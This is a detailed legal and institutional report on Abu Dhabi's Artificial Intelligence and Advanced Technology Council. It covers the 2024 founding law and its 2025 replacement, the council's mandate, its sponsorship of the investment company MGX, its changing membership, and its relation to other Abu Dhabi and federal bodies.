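# The founding of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024 and its legal mandate

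## The law of January 2024 and how it was announced

On 22 January 2024 the government of Abu Dhabi announced that Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, acting as Ruler of the emirate, had issued a law creating the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC). The council's job was to develop and carry out Abu Dhabi's policies on research, infrastructure and investment in artificial intelligence (AI) and other advanced technology.

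The announcement did not give the law's number. It was Law No. 3 of 2024, according to the October 2025 issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2025), the Arabic edition of the Official Gazette. That law is no longer in force. On 13 October 2025 the Ruler signed Law No. 5 of 2025, which reorganises the council and, in Article 15, repeals the 2024 law. The AIATC continues to exist, and the regulations and decisions it issued under the 2024 law remain in force until they are replaced, as long as they do not conflict with the new law.

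### An emirate law

Abu Dhabi is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), each of which has its own ruler, government and legislation. The UAE's constitution assigns certain subjects, such as defence and foreign affairs, to the federation and leaves the rest to the emirates. An emirate can therefore set up a body to steer its own research and investment.

Sheikh Mohamed is both President of the UAE and Ruler of Abu Dhabi, so he issues both federal and Abu Dhabi laws. The federation also has a Law No. 3 of 2024, on the council that issues fatwas, or religious rulings. UAE Legislation's *Federal Law No. (3) of 2024 Regarding the UAE Council for Fatwa* (2024) shows that he issued it as President after reviewing the constitution, with the approval of the federal Cabinet and the Federal National Council and the ratification of the Federal Supreme Council, in which the seven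 rulers sit. Abu Dhabi laws do not go through these federal bodies. He issues them as "Ruler of Abu Dhabi", usually after the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, has approved them. The phrase "in his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi" in the 2024 announcement therefore means that the law applies only in that emirate and has no force in Dubai or Sharjah.

The Arab Lawyers Network (شبكة المحامين العرب), a private legal publisher, lists six measures named Law No. 3 of 2024 in its index of the year's UAE legislation, so the number alone does not identify the council's law. One of the six is the federal law on fatwas, and the others come from Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman and Ras Al Khaimah. Dubai's sets up a foundation for community contributions, and Ajman's taxes foreign banks.

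An Abu Dhabi law can help implement a federal one. Law No. 5 of 2023, published in the March issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023), makes the emirate's Department of Energy the local authority for applying a federal law on trade in petroleum products. Nothing in the AIATC announcement suggests a similar arrangement. The 2025 law begins by listing the four earlier laws on which it is based, all of them Abu Dhabi laws.

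### Laws, decrees and resolutions

The Ruler and the Executive Council can use several legal instruments, and the October 2025 Gazette contains an example of each of the main ones.

| Instrument | Who signs | The Executive Council's part | Example from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The Ruler | Approves the text first | No. 5, reorganising the AIATC |
| Amiri decree | The Ruler | Approved this one first | No. 8, declaring nature reserves |
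| Ruler's resolution | The Ruler | None mentioned | No. 4, naming the AIATC's board afresh |
| Executive Council resolution | The Executive Council's Secretary-General | Takes the decision itself | No. 160, forming a committee on school and university sports championships |

New public bodies in Abu Dhabi are usually created by law. For example, the Ruler created the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the government's communications arm, by Law No. 4 of 2023, which appears in the January issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023). The instrument used for appointments varies. In March 2023 the Ruler named the board of the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development by Amiri decree, while the Executive Council named the trustees of Khalifa University by its own resolution. For the AIATC the Ruler used a Ruler's resolution.

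Law No. 20 of 2023, which creates a centre for managing hazardous materials, shows the form such an establishing law takes. It fills most of the December issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023). The Ruler first lists the legislation he has reviewed, six emirate laws and two federal ones, and notes the Executive Council's approval. Twenty articles then define terms, give the centre legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name), list its tasks, and cover its director, money and staff. The law ends with the Ruler's name and the date of issue, 15 December 2023, which is also given in the Islamic calendar. Article 20 made the law effective on its publication in the Gazette, which came on 31 December, sixteen days after the law was signed.

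Other laws take effect on the day they are signed. The Ruler signed the petroleum law of 2023 on 10 March, and it was binding for three weeks before the Gazette published it on 31 March. Similarly, the 2025 law on the AIATC was signed and took effect on 13 October, and was published on 31 October. Publication can also fall in the following year. Law No. 16 of 2022, on licences for drivers and vehicles, appeared in the January 2023 Gazette.

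An Abu Dhabi law can have different dates for its signature, press announcement, publication and entry into force. For Law No. 3 of 2024, only the announcement date is certain.

### The Media Office's statement

The Abu Dhabi Media Office's statement is five short paragraphs long. Aletihad's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law* (2024) reproduced it at 21:06 on 22 January and added little beyond the government posts of the new chairman and vice chairman.

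The statement's first paragraph reports that Sheikh Mohamed, in his capacity as Ruler, has issued a law establishing the council. According to the second paragraph, the council "will be responsible for developing and implementing policies and strategies" on research, infrastructure and investments in AI and advanced technology in Abu Dhabi. This press officer's summary is the most detail the statement gives about the law's content. It does not specify whether the law contained one broad task or many narrow ones, or what the council could do if another part of government ignored its policies.

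The third paragraph covers a second instrument, a Ruler's resolution appointing Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan as chairman, along with a vice chairman and four members. Because the law does not name the members, the Ruler can change the membership without changing the mandate. He did so twice in 2025, by Resolutions No. 1 and No. 4, whereas changing the mandate required a new law.

From here the statement is mostly about purpose. The fourth paragraph cites a "strong belief in the importance of technological leadership" and, two sentences later, a strategy to make the emirate a world-leading hub for investment, partnerships and talent. The sentence in between, that the council "will develop plans and research programmes" with local and global partners, could be a paraphrase of a clause of the law or only a description of what officials hoped the council would do.

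The last paragraph credits the council's creation to Sheikh Mohamed's "bold vision" and says the council is expected to help the "post-hydrocarbon economy", meaning an Abu Dhabi that no longer depends on oil and gas. It explains why the government wanted the council, but gives the council no further powers and places no duty on anyone.

The statement omits the date the law was signed, the date it took effect, the council's budget and the council's relation to older bodies. A reader needs the law itself for those details.

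### The search for Law No. 3

The Abu Dhabi Government's *Policies and Legislations* page describes the Gazette as a monthly first published in 1965 and lists English editions up to the end of 2023, so this report uses the Arabic editions for 2024. Law No. 3 does not appear in the March or June issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2024). The March issue contains Law No. 4, on prisons, which the law renames reform and rehabilitation centres, and the June issue contains Law No. 6, on the emirate's Judicial Department.

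The law's number suggests that it was published in the January or February 2024 issue of the Gazette, but this is a guess because the Gazette does not print laws strictly in order. In 2023, it published Laws No. 1 and No. 4 in January and Nos. 5 to 7 in March, but Nos. 2 and 3 were in neither issue. The law could therefore also have appeared in April or May 2024.

The Arab Lawyers Network compiled its index from what the Gazette and government websites had published. The index includes Law No. 3, under a title that translates as "establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council", so there is no good reason to think that the government kept the law secret. The index also marks the law as neither amending nor repealing any earlier legislation. If that is right, Law No. 3 did not change the 2020 law behind the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an older Abu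 Dhabi body for research and development.

The exact date of signature is uncertain. The law belongs to the 2024 series, and the Ruler had issued it by the evening of 22 January, so he must have signed it between 1 and 22 January. Many accounts nevertheless treat 22 January as the founding date. The UAE Embassy, in a notice about the AIATC's investment company MGX, says Sheikh Mohamed established the council that day.

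That may be correct, but Abu Dhabi does not always announce a measure on the day the Ruler signs it. He signed the resolution on the AIATC's new board on 20 October 2025, and the state news agency's report, carried in Sharjah 24's *UAE President reconstitutes AI & Advanced Technology Council* (2025), came out on 23 October. Law No. 1 of 2024, which created the Abu Dhabi Heritage Authority, may be another example. Lokmat Times' *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law* (2024) reported it on 24 January, two days after the news of Law No. 3. If the government numbers its laws in the order they are signed, Law No. 1 was signed before Law No. 3 but announced after it.

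It is just as uncertain when the law took effect. If the drafters followed the model of the hazardous materials law, the AIATC legally existed only once the Gazette was published, perhaps weeks after the news. If they followed the petroleum law, it existed as soon as the law was signed, possibly before the public heard of it.

One outside source may preserve some of the 2024 law's wording. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists tasks for the council that are missing from the Media Office's English statement, such as identifying investment priorities and launching research initiatives. Article 4 of the 2025 law contains both in almost the same words. The database's staff may have worked from the 2024 law or a fuller announcement, and the drafters of the 2025 law may have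 kept the clauses. But the entry's description is undated, so the phrases could instead have come from the 2025 law.

### How the news changed in the retelling

The first detail that news reports omitted or played down was that Sheikh Mohamed had acted as Ruler of Abu Dhabi. Gulf Today's *UAE President establishes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) left this title out of the headline but kept it in the opening sentence. The Jerusalem Post's short report calls him only the president of the United Arab Emirates, although it quotes the Media Office referring to "the emirate". CDO Magazine's *UAE Establishes AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) went further by attributing the council itself to the UAE in its headline and describing it as shaping "the country's digital landscape", although the text mentions the Ruler of Abu Dhabi.

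This mistake matters more in a reference work than in a headline. Digital Policy Alert attributes the law to the President of the UAE, gives its level of implementation as "national" and files it under "central government". A researcher who used those labels to count national AI authorities would wrongly include a council that belongs to Abu Dhabi, one of the federation's seven emirates. The confusion is understandable, since the embassy, an official source, also names Sheikh Mohamed only as President.

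Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) suggested that the new body "arguably" moves technology policy closer to the Ruler and the Executive Council. The newsletter gives both of Sheikh Mohamed's offices correctly and presents its point about policy as an inference. The Media Office's statement cannot confirm that inference because it does not specify who the council reports to.

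The most misleading headline, "New Artificial Intelligence Law Issued", appeared in the legal press, above Lexis' *Abu Dhabi* (2024), a news item of 26 January citing Arabian Business. The item correctly explains that the law establishes a council. But it also makes the Media Office's ambiguous sentence about plans and research programmes more definite. The Media Office described the council as developing them, while the item calls the council "responsible" for them, which sounds like a clause of the law.

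The January 2024 announcement contains no rules for people who build or use AI systems, unlike the European Union's AI Act. The federation's general AI documents of the period did not set binding rules either. The Library of Congress (2024) describes both the UAE's ethics guidelines of December 2022 and its AI charter of June 2024 as non-binding. The word "regulation" does not appear in the January announcement, but the Abu Dhabi Media Office used it when announcing the new board in October 2025. *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* credits the council with having driven "the regulation, implementation, and development" of AI policies.

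However, a provision's absence from a press statement is weak evidence that the law lacks it, and an establishing law can also contain other provisions, such as penalties. The 2023 hazardous materials law is titled as an establishing law, but it also punishes anyone who handles such materials in breach of its rules with at least a year in prison, a fine of at least one million dirhams, or both. The 2025 law on the AIATC is a better guide to what the 2024 law probably contained, and none of its sixteen articles creates an offence or a penalty. Article 11 requires companies and public bodies working in the sector to carry out the council's decisions. The council could therefore issue binding rules for AI developers under the 2025 law, but whether it could already do so under the 2024 law depends on the text of Law No. 3.

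## What the council was empowered to do

According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's January 2024 statement, the main official account of the council's original powers, the council was responsible for "developing" and "implementing" policies on research, infrastructure and investment. The extent of its powers depends on what those two words mean in each area.

### Developing and implementing policy

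Developing a policy means working out what the government should aim for and how to achieve it. This could mean choosing which research fields Abu Dhabi pays for; planning infrastructure such as data centres and their electricity supply; or deciding which technologies the emirate's public funds should invest in.

A body that develops policies may not have the power to approve them. For example, Law No. 29 of 2019, published in the Abu Dhabi Government's October 2019 Gazette, created the Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority, which could "propose general policies" but needed the Executive Council to approve them. The authority could set research priorities and run funding programmes itself. It approved grant payments when universities and individual researchers applied, but could only give an opinion when government bodies applied on behalf of companies and other non-academic institutions.

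An Abu Dhabi body can advise on one matter and decide another. The January 2024 statement does not specify who approves the AIATC's policies, but the word "implementing" suggests that the council was more than an advisory body. Implementing a policy, unlike recommending one, requires money, staff or authority over others.

Reports of the council's meetings suggest that it relied on its authority over other organisations. In June 2025, members heard updates on projects run by the state holding company ADQ, the ATRC and the telecoms group e&, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. Updates at an October 2025 meeting concerned ADQ, the oil company ADNOC, a government department and a university, the Media Office reported under the same headline.

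The council also reviewed the government's digital strategy at the October meeting. The Department of Government Enablement implements that strategy, and its *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* puts the spending at 13 billion dirhams over 2025–2027. In these cases other bodies did the work and the council followed their progress.

The statement refers to research programmes with local and global partners, which would permit joint projects with foreign universities or companies. It does not specify whether the council could sign the contracts. In the 2019 law, one clause required the research authority to build partnerships, and a separate clause allowed it to conclude agreements with institutions inside and outside the UAE.

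### The longer list of tasks

Some of the extra tasks listed by Digital Policy Alert have more official support than others.

The council's best-supported task is drawing up financing and investment plans with local and international partners. At the June 2025 meeting, its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, said its work included "formulating funding, investment, and research programmes" with such partners. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) carried his remarks on 4 June, four months before the Ruler signed the 2025 law. Officials were therefore describing this task as part of the council's work while the 2024 law was still in force, although the chairman's summary does not prove that the law itself assigned it.

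According to the database, the council's tasks also include identifying priorities and "mechanisms" for investment in research and development, and launching its own initiatives. Mechanisms could include grants, funds or new companies. No official source from before October 2025 confirms these tasks, so the evidence that the 2024 law assigned them is second-hand.

The database's wording also covers developing "supporting digital infrastructure", whereas the January 2024 statement names infrastructure only as a subject for policy. A council with a policy role could plan a data centre for others to build, while the database's wording could let the council build one itself.

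The list resembles Abu Dhabi legislation. Article 4 of the 2019 law directed the research authority to determine priorities, prepare funding programmes and launch research initiatives. This resemblance makes it more likely that the database entry summarises legal clauses, but they could come from either the 2024 law or the 2025 one.

### MGX and the power to invest

The council first used its investment role publicly on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after the news of its founding. According to G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, the council announced the creation of MGX, a technology investment company. Its "foundational partners" were Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX would invest in AI infrastructure such as data centres, in semiconductors, and in AI models and their applications.

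The announcement does not make clear who created MGX. Sheikh Tahnoon said "we are establishing a UAE national champion", but he was speaking as chairman of the council and was also about to chair MGX. Two later accounts from the Abu Dhabi Media Office are clearer. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting* says the council announced MGX's establishment "through a partnership between Mubadala and G42". *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting* also attributes the founding to that partnership, and describes the council separately.

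None of these statements names the council as an owner. The Edge Malaysia reported in March 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Abu Dhabi's government would initially fund MGX with new capital and that MGX's assets could pass $100 billion within a few years. Government funding would not by itself make the council a shareholder.

The public register of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone, includes an entry titled *MGX Fund ILP*. It lists a fund established on 8 May 2024 and managed by MGX Fund Management Limited, a company separate from the council. The entry does not identify the fund's ultimate owner.

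The council's influence is clearest in its overlap with MGX's board. Four of MGX's five original directors sat on the council, which then had six members. The fifth was MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi. Largely the same people therefore set Abu Dhabi's AI investment policy and ran a company that invested under it. They still acted in two capacities. For example, MGX's own board approved the company's governance and financial arrangements at its first meeting.

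MGX later made very large investments, including a stake in OpenAI, $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and a holding in the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States (The National, 2026).

The evidence best supports saying that the council "sponsored" MGX. It announced the company as part of an investment strategy for the emirate and shared most of its directors. That is good evidence that the council could steer public investment, but not that it could found companies or hold shares itself. For comparison, the fourteen tasks in Article 4 of the 2019 law include neither.

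### How official descriptions changed

Officials have described the council's job in different ways since 2024. The October 2026 description below comes from the state news agency WAM, and the others come from the Media Office.

| Date | The council's role | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Develops and implements policies and strategies | Research, infrastructure and investments |
| February 2025 | Regulates, implements and develops policies and strategies | AI and advanced technologies |
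| June 2025 | Develops and implements policies and strategies | Investments, research and applications |
| October 2025, council meeting | Proposes policies | Use of AI, research, and public-private cooperation |
| October 2025, new board | Has driven the regulation, implementation and development of policies and strategies | AI and advanced technologies |
| October 2026 | Is the highest authority, and sets policies, frameworks and priorities | Projects, investments and research |

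The word "regulating" first appeared in February 2025, when the Ruler issued a resolution changing the council's membership. Akin Gump's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) dates the resolution to 12 February. The Abu Dhabi Media Office reported no amendment to the law and wrote that the council had been regulating "since its establishment in January 2024", so it was not presenting regulation as a new power. In June Sheikh Tahnoon described the council's "core objective" without using the word "regulating".

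The 2019 law let the Executive Council add, remove or transfer the research authority's powers by its own decision. If Law No. 3 of 2024 contained a similar clause, the AIATC could have gained regulatory powers before February 2025 without a new law. But none of the official statements mentions such a decision, and a change of wording is the simpler explanation.

Translation may also partly explain why the February statement has the council regulating "policies and strategies". The wording is odd because governments usually regulate companies or activities. The Arabic word *tanzim* can mean either regulating or organising, and "organising policies" would make more sense. In January 2024, Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi issues new AI law, introduces council to develop sector* had already reported that the emirate wanted to "develop and regulate" the sector, although the official statement it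 was covering did not mention regulation.

The weaker verb "proposing", from October 2025, probably has a different origin. The UAE Government's *Artificial intelligence in government policies* describes a separate federal body, the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence, which proposes policies to create an AI-friendly ecosystem, encourage research and promote collaboration between the public and private sectors, "including international institutions". The Media Office's sentence about the AIATC makes the same points in the same order and repeats that last phrase. The office may have adapted the description of the federal council, so the sentence is poor evidence that the AIATC had lost the power to implement policy.

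Only the October 2026 description in the table clearly comes after a change in the law. By then, the 2025 law, which makes the council's decisions binding on the sector, had been in force for almost a year. "Highest authority" reasonably summarizes the council's position under that law, but it is not evidence of the council's powers in 2024.

### The meeting of 6 October 2026

The October 2026 description closes a report by WAM, published in the newspaper Al Bayan, on a council meeting held that day. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired it. The agenda had five subjects:

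- developments at the UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi
- research and innovation in AI
- training specialists and attracting them from abroad
- support for open-source AI models
- the Abu Dhabi government's progress towards running entirely on AI by 2027

The agenda fits the original mandate well. The campus is infrastructure, and research was one of the three policy fields named in January 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon said the priority was to direct investments, research and international partnerships towards building a scientific and technological base in the emirate, so that its institutions could produce knowledge and found new industries.

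WAM uses the word "reviewed" to describe what the council did, and does not mention a vote, a budget or an instruction to another body. The council may have taken decisions that WAM left out, but in the published account it supervised work and set a direction.

The council's authority over the campus may also be limited. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* describes a planned five-gigawatt site whose computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE and the United States are to regulate access to it together. The council can discuss the campus and plan around it, but the two countries decide who may use its computers.

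### Is the council a regulator?

The Media Office's standing page, *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, says only that the council "guides" policies and strategies. A regulator normally sets binding rules, checks compliance and acts on breaches, but official statements about the AIATC do not mention licences, inspections, fines or safety duties for AI developers.

Chambers' legal commentary *Building the World's First AI-Native Government* goes further, crediting the council with "developing and implementing regulatory frameworks". The Media Office's statements on the council's founding, membership and meetings do not use that term, so the claim is best read as the commentator's interpretation.

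The law firm Galadari, in *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC)*, called it "noteworthy" that the law establishing the council came only a few months after the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the UAE and 27 other countries agreed to cooperate on AI safety. The firm saw the law as a sign that the UAE was keeping pace with global trends.

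This is an argument from timing. Galadari does not cite a clause on safety, and its account of the council's tasks follows the Media Office's. The UAE signed the declaration, while the law is Abu Dhabi's alone. The declaration may have influenced the law's drafters, but that would not be evidence that the council had any safety duties. The closest official language is Sheikh Tahnoon's remark about AI's "responsible and inclusive development", which he made at the launch of MGX as an aim for that investment company.

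Official statements from January 2024 to October 2026 do not mention a licensing scheme for AI companies. This is fairly strong evidence that the council was not licensing them, because a working scheme would be hard to leave out when companies have to know that they need a licence and where to apply. It is only weak evidence that the law did not allow the council to start licensing, since a short press statement could easily omit a power to make rules later.

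A clause in the 2025 law preserves the council's earlier regulations, which suggests that the council could already issue regulations of some kind. However, such clauses are often routine, and the regulations could have covered only the council's own procedures.

The 2025 law makes the council's decisions binding but sets no penalty for ignoring them, so the council has only part of a regulator's role. The federal government has not clearly taken on the rest. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* announced a federal body meant to unify public data, AI and digital government, which is closer to running public services than to supervising AI developers.

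### What an establishing law can settle

The 2019 law also gives an idea of what Law No. 3 of 2024 may have contained beyond a list of tasks. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then Ruler, signed the earlier law on 30 October 2019. Its fifteen articles deal with a research body in the same emirate, so it is a closer comparison than most. The table compares its main provisions with what is known from official statements about the AIATC under the 2024 law.

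| Matter | Law No. 29 of 2019 | The AIATC under the 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Independent, with full legal capacity (Article 2) | Unknown |
| Parent body | Department of Education and Knowledge, unless the Executive Council chooses another (Article 2) | Unknown |
| Tasks | Fourteen listed tasks (Article 4) | Known in outline |
| Approval of policies | By the Executive Council (Article 4) | Unknown |
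| Leadership | An optional chairman and a director-general (Articles 5 and 6) | Known: a chairman, a vice chairman and four members, all named by the Ruler |
| Reporting | To the department every six months, or on request (Article 8) | Unknown |
| Income | Government funds, approved donations and outside research money (Article 10) | Unknown |
| Audit | External auditors appointed by the department (Article 12) | Unknown |
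| Staff | The emirate's ordinary employment rules (Article 13) | Unknown |

The two bodies differ most visibly in their leadership. The research authority answered to a department, and the Executive Council appointed its director-general. It could have a board of trustees, but only as an advisory body. The Ruler himself appointed the AIATC's members, who included the Crown Prince and a deputy ruler. The AIATC's drafters may therefore have seen little need for clauses like those that placed the research authority under a department.

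The 2019 law also gave the authority financial freedoms of a kind that a short announcement would be unlikely to mention. Outside funding for a particular project stayed out of the authority's approved budget, and its scientific research contracts were exempt from the emirate's ordinary financial rules. Similar exemptions would have made it easier for the AIATC to pay for research directly.

Legal personality matters most for the council's investment role. Without it, the council could not have owned shares in MGX or signed a research contract in its own name, and another part of the government would have had to do so.

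## Where the council sits in Abu Dhabi's government

The official announcements of the AIATC's founding, membership and meetings do not name a body it reports to. Its membership is the best guide to its position, because the Ruler filled the council with people who already ran other institutions. In January 2024 those institutions included the emirate's cabinet, its finance department, a sovereign wealth fund and the AI company G42.

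### The six original members

The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Ruler's brother and was already a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, as Gulf Today noted at the time. He was also the UAE's national security adviser, a federal post. According to Middle East AI News, he also chaired the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), a sovereign wealth fund; the state holding company ADQ; the conglomerate International Holding Company; and G42.

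The vice chairman, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, is the Ruler's son. He was Crown Prince and chaired the Executive Council.

The other four members held senior posts in government bodies or companies. Khaldoon Al Mubarak was chief executive of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. Jassem Al Zaabi chaired Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance and was vice chairman of the UAE's central bank. Faisal Al Bannai was secretary-general of the ATRC and chairman of EDGE, a defence technology group. Peng Xiao was chief executive of G42, where Sheikh Tahnoon also held a senior post.

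As a member of the AIATC, Department of Finance chairman Al Zaabi could object to the cost of a plan while the council was still discussing it, instead of waiting for a formal request for money. A seat on the council does not put a member's institution, including the Department of Finance, under the council's authority.

Some members hold other policy-related posts. Al Mubarak, for example, chairs the Executive Affairs Authority, a government advisory agency, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers officials* (2025).

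### The additions of 2025

The Ruler's two resolutions of 2025 added members to the council without removing any. The first, on 12 February, increased its membership from six to nine, and the second, on 20 October, increased it to eleven. The offices in the table come from Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council* (2025) and *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025).

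| New member | Joined | Office held at the time | What the office brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | February 2025 | Chairman of the Abu Dhabi Executive Office and of the President's Office for Strategic Affairs | Influence over which emirate laws get drafted |
| Sultan Al Jaber | February 2025 | Federal Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology | A link to federal industrial policy |
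| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | February 2025 | Federal Minister of Investment and chief executive of ADQ | A link to federal investment policy, and ADQ's management |
| Humaid Abushibs | October 2025 | President of the UAE Accountability Authority | Experience of auditing public money |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | October 2025 | Chairman of the Department of Government Enablement | Control of the government's own digital systems |

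Al Mazrouei's influence over new laws comes from a 2024 Executive Office circular. It requires all government authorities in the emirate to ask the office's permission before they start drafting a local law, according to Galadari's *Enhancing Local Legislative Governance*. The AIATC would normally need this permission for any new legislation it wants, and Al Mazrouei, who heads the office, is now one of its members.

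The October resolution also made Al Mubarak the council's secretary general, the Abu Dhabi Media Office reported. The January 2024 and February 2025 announcements had not mentioned such a post. At the ATRC, the secretary general runs daily work. If the AIATC's post is similar, Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, now also runs the daily work of the council that sets investment policy.

Middle East AI News said the October changes were probably meant to align policy more closely with the emirate's technology plans, including its digital strategy. That would explain the appointment of Al Kuttab, whose department carries out the strategy, but not why the Ruler added the head of an audit body. The Ruler may also have changed the board because he had signed the new law on the council a week earlier, and a reorganised body often gets a new board.

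### The Executive Council

The Executive Council deals with the whole of the emirate's government, while the AIATC deals only with technology. At an Executive Council meeting in September 2026, Sheikh Khaled approved an expansion of the emirate's "Liveability Strategy" and a nurseries project, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

The Ruler appoints the members of both the Executive Council and the AIATC. He re-formed the Executive Council by an Amiri decree published in the Abu Dhabi Government's March 2023 Gazette. No official announcement places one council above the other. WAM calls the AIATC the "highest authority" in its field, which could mean that its decisions there do not need the Executive Council's approval. But the Executive Council approved the 2025 law that gives the AIATC its current powers, and would normally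 have to approve any amendment.

In practice, senior officials connect the two councils. Sheikh Khaled chairs the Executive Council and is vice chairman of the AIATC. Saif Saeed Ghobash, the Executive Council's secretary-general and head of the Crown Prince's office, is not a member of the AIATC, but he attended its October 2026 meeting along with all eleven members, according to WAM.

### The Advanced Technology Research Council

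The ATRC is the body most easily confused with the AIATC. The ATRC's founding law, Law No. 14 of 2020, appears in the Abu Dhabi Government's May 2020 Gazette. It repealed Law No. 29 of 2019 and replaced a research authority that the Ruler had created less than seven months before.

The 2020 law defines the ATRC's field as research and development in all areas of technology, and lists AI and robotics among its examples. The ATRC proposes policy, sets priorities, pays grants and runs research programmes. It can also establish companies or contribute to them, a power that the 2019 law did not list. Abu Dhabi's lawmakers could therefore explicitly give a technology body the power to found companies, but it is unknown whether they did so for the AIATC in 2024.

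The ATRC comes under the Executive Council, which must approve its policies and budget and can add or remove ATRC functions. The ATRC reports to the Executive Council every three months, and the Executive Council's chairman appoints the ATRC's board.

The two technology councils' legal mandates overlap because both cover AI research policy. The ATRC proposes that policy to the Executive Council, while the AIATC develops and implements it. No published source describes how they divide the work or shows the ATRC reporting to the AIATC. The ATRC is probably among the public bodies that must carry out the AIATC's decisions under the 2025 law, although the law that places the ATRC under the Executive Council may still be in force.

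The two councils also share a growing number of members. In August 2023 Sheikh Khaled re-formed the ATRC's board with himself as chairman and six other members, according to that month's Abu Dhabi Government Gazette. Three of those seven, Sheikh Khaled, Al Mubarak and Al Bannai, were among the AIATC's original members. Al Jaber and Al Suwaidi joined the AIATC in February 2025 and Al Kuttab in October, so six of the seven now sit on it.

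The ATRC has remained active, and Al Bayan reported on 12 October 2026 that Dubai's crown prince had attended one of its meetings, along with Al Bannai and the federal minister for AI. They saw software for defence, security and crisis management that combines data from several sources to help officials make decisions. The company Tactica AI had built it from technology developed at the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The AIATC had met six days earlier to review the emirate's AI plans as a whole. As the two meetings illustrate, the ATRC is usually closer to the research, while the AIATC is closer to decisions about what the emirate should pursue.

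### The AI university

In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon, the AIATC's chairman, re-formed the board of trustees of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) on the Ruler's directives. MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) lists Al Mubarak as chairman, with Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao and Ghobash among the members. The other trustees include Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD.

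By contrast, the Executive Council named Khalifa University's trustees in 2023. The AI university may therefore answer to the AIATC or its chairman in a way that other universities do not. However, the announcement identifies Sheikh Tahnoon as both Deputy Ruler and chairman of the AIATC, and does not specify which office gave him the power to choose the trustees.

### The Department of Government Enablement

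The Department of Government Enablement is responsible for how the emirate's government itself uses AI. The Ruler created it four months before the AIATC, by Law No. 14 of 2023, published in the Abu Dhabi Government's September 2023 Gazette. The department replaced four bodies, including the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority and the emirate's human resources authority.

The law puts the department in charge of "digital affairs", which the law defines to include AI, cloud systems, cybersecurity and government data. The department manages the systems that government bodies share, approves electronic connections between them and reviews their digital projects. It proposes general policy to the Executive Council for approval and sends periodic reports to the Executive Office. A health department that wanted to use AI to schedule appointments would therefore deal with this department.

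Its enforcement powers are also much clearer than the AIATC's. It can fine violators up to 10 million dirhams, suspend an activity or close an entity, and some of its staff can inspect companies working in its sector. These powers cover the department's own field, which also includes government hiring and purchasing, and do not give it general authority to regulate AI developers.

The department carries out the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, which aims to create an "AI-native government" by 2027, where AI would be part of ordinary government work and not just added to a few services. In November 2026, as the strategy neared its final year, Rasheed (2026) reported on the government's plans for a technology fair in *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026*. The number of projects does not measure how much of the government's work AI already does.

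Middle East AI News says the AIATC has "ultimate responsibility" for strategic investments in this transformation. When the Media Office announced the October 2025 board, it said only that the council's work "aligns with" the strategy. The AIATC's reviews of the strategy show that it oversees the work, but by law the department still submits its policies to the Executive Council.

### The federal bodies

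The federation has its own AI institutions, which answer to the federal Cabinet. Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, is not a member of the AIATC.

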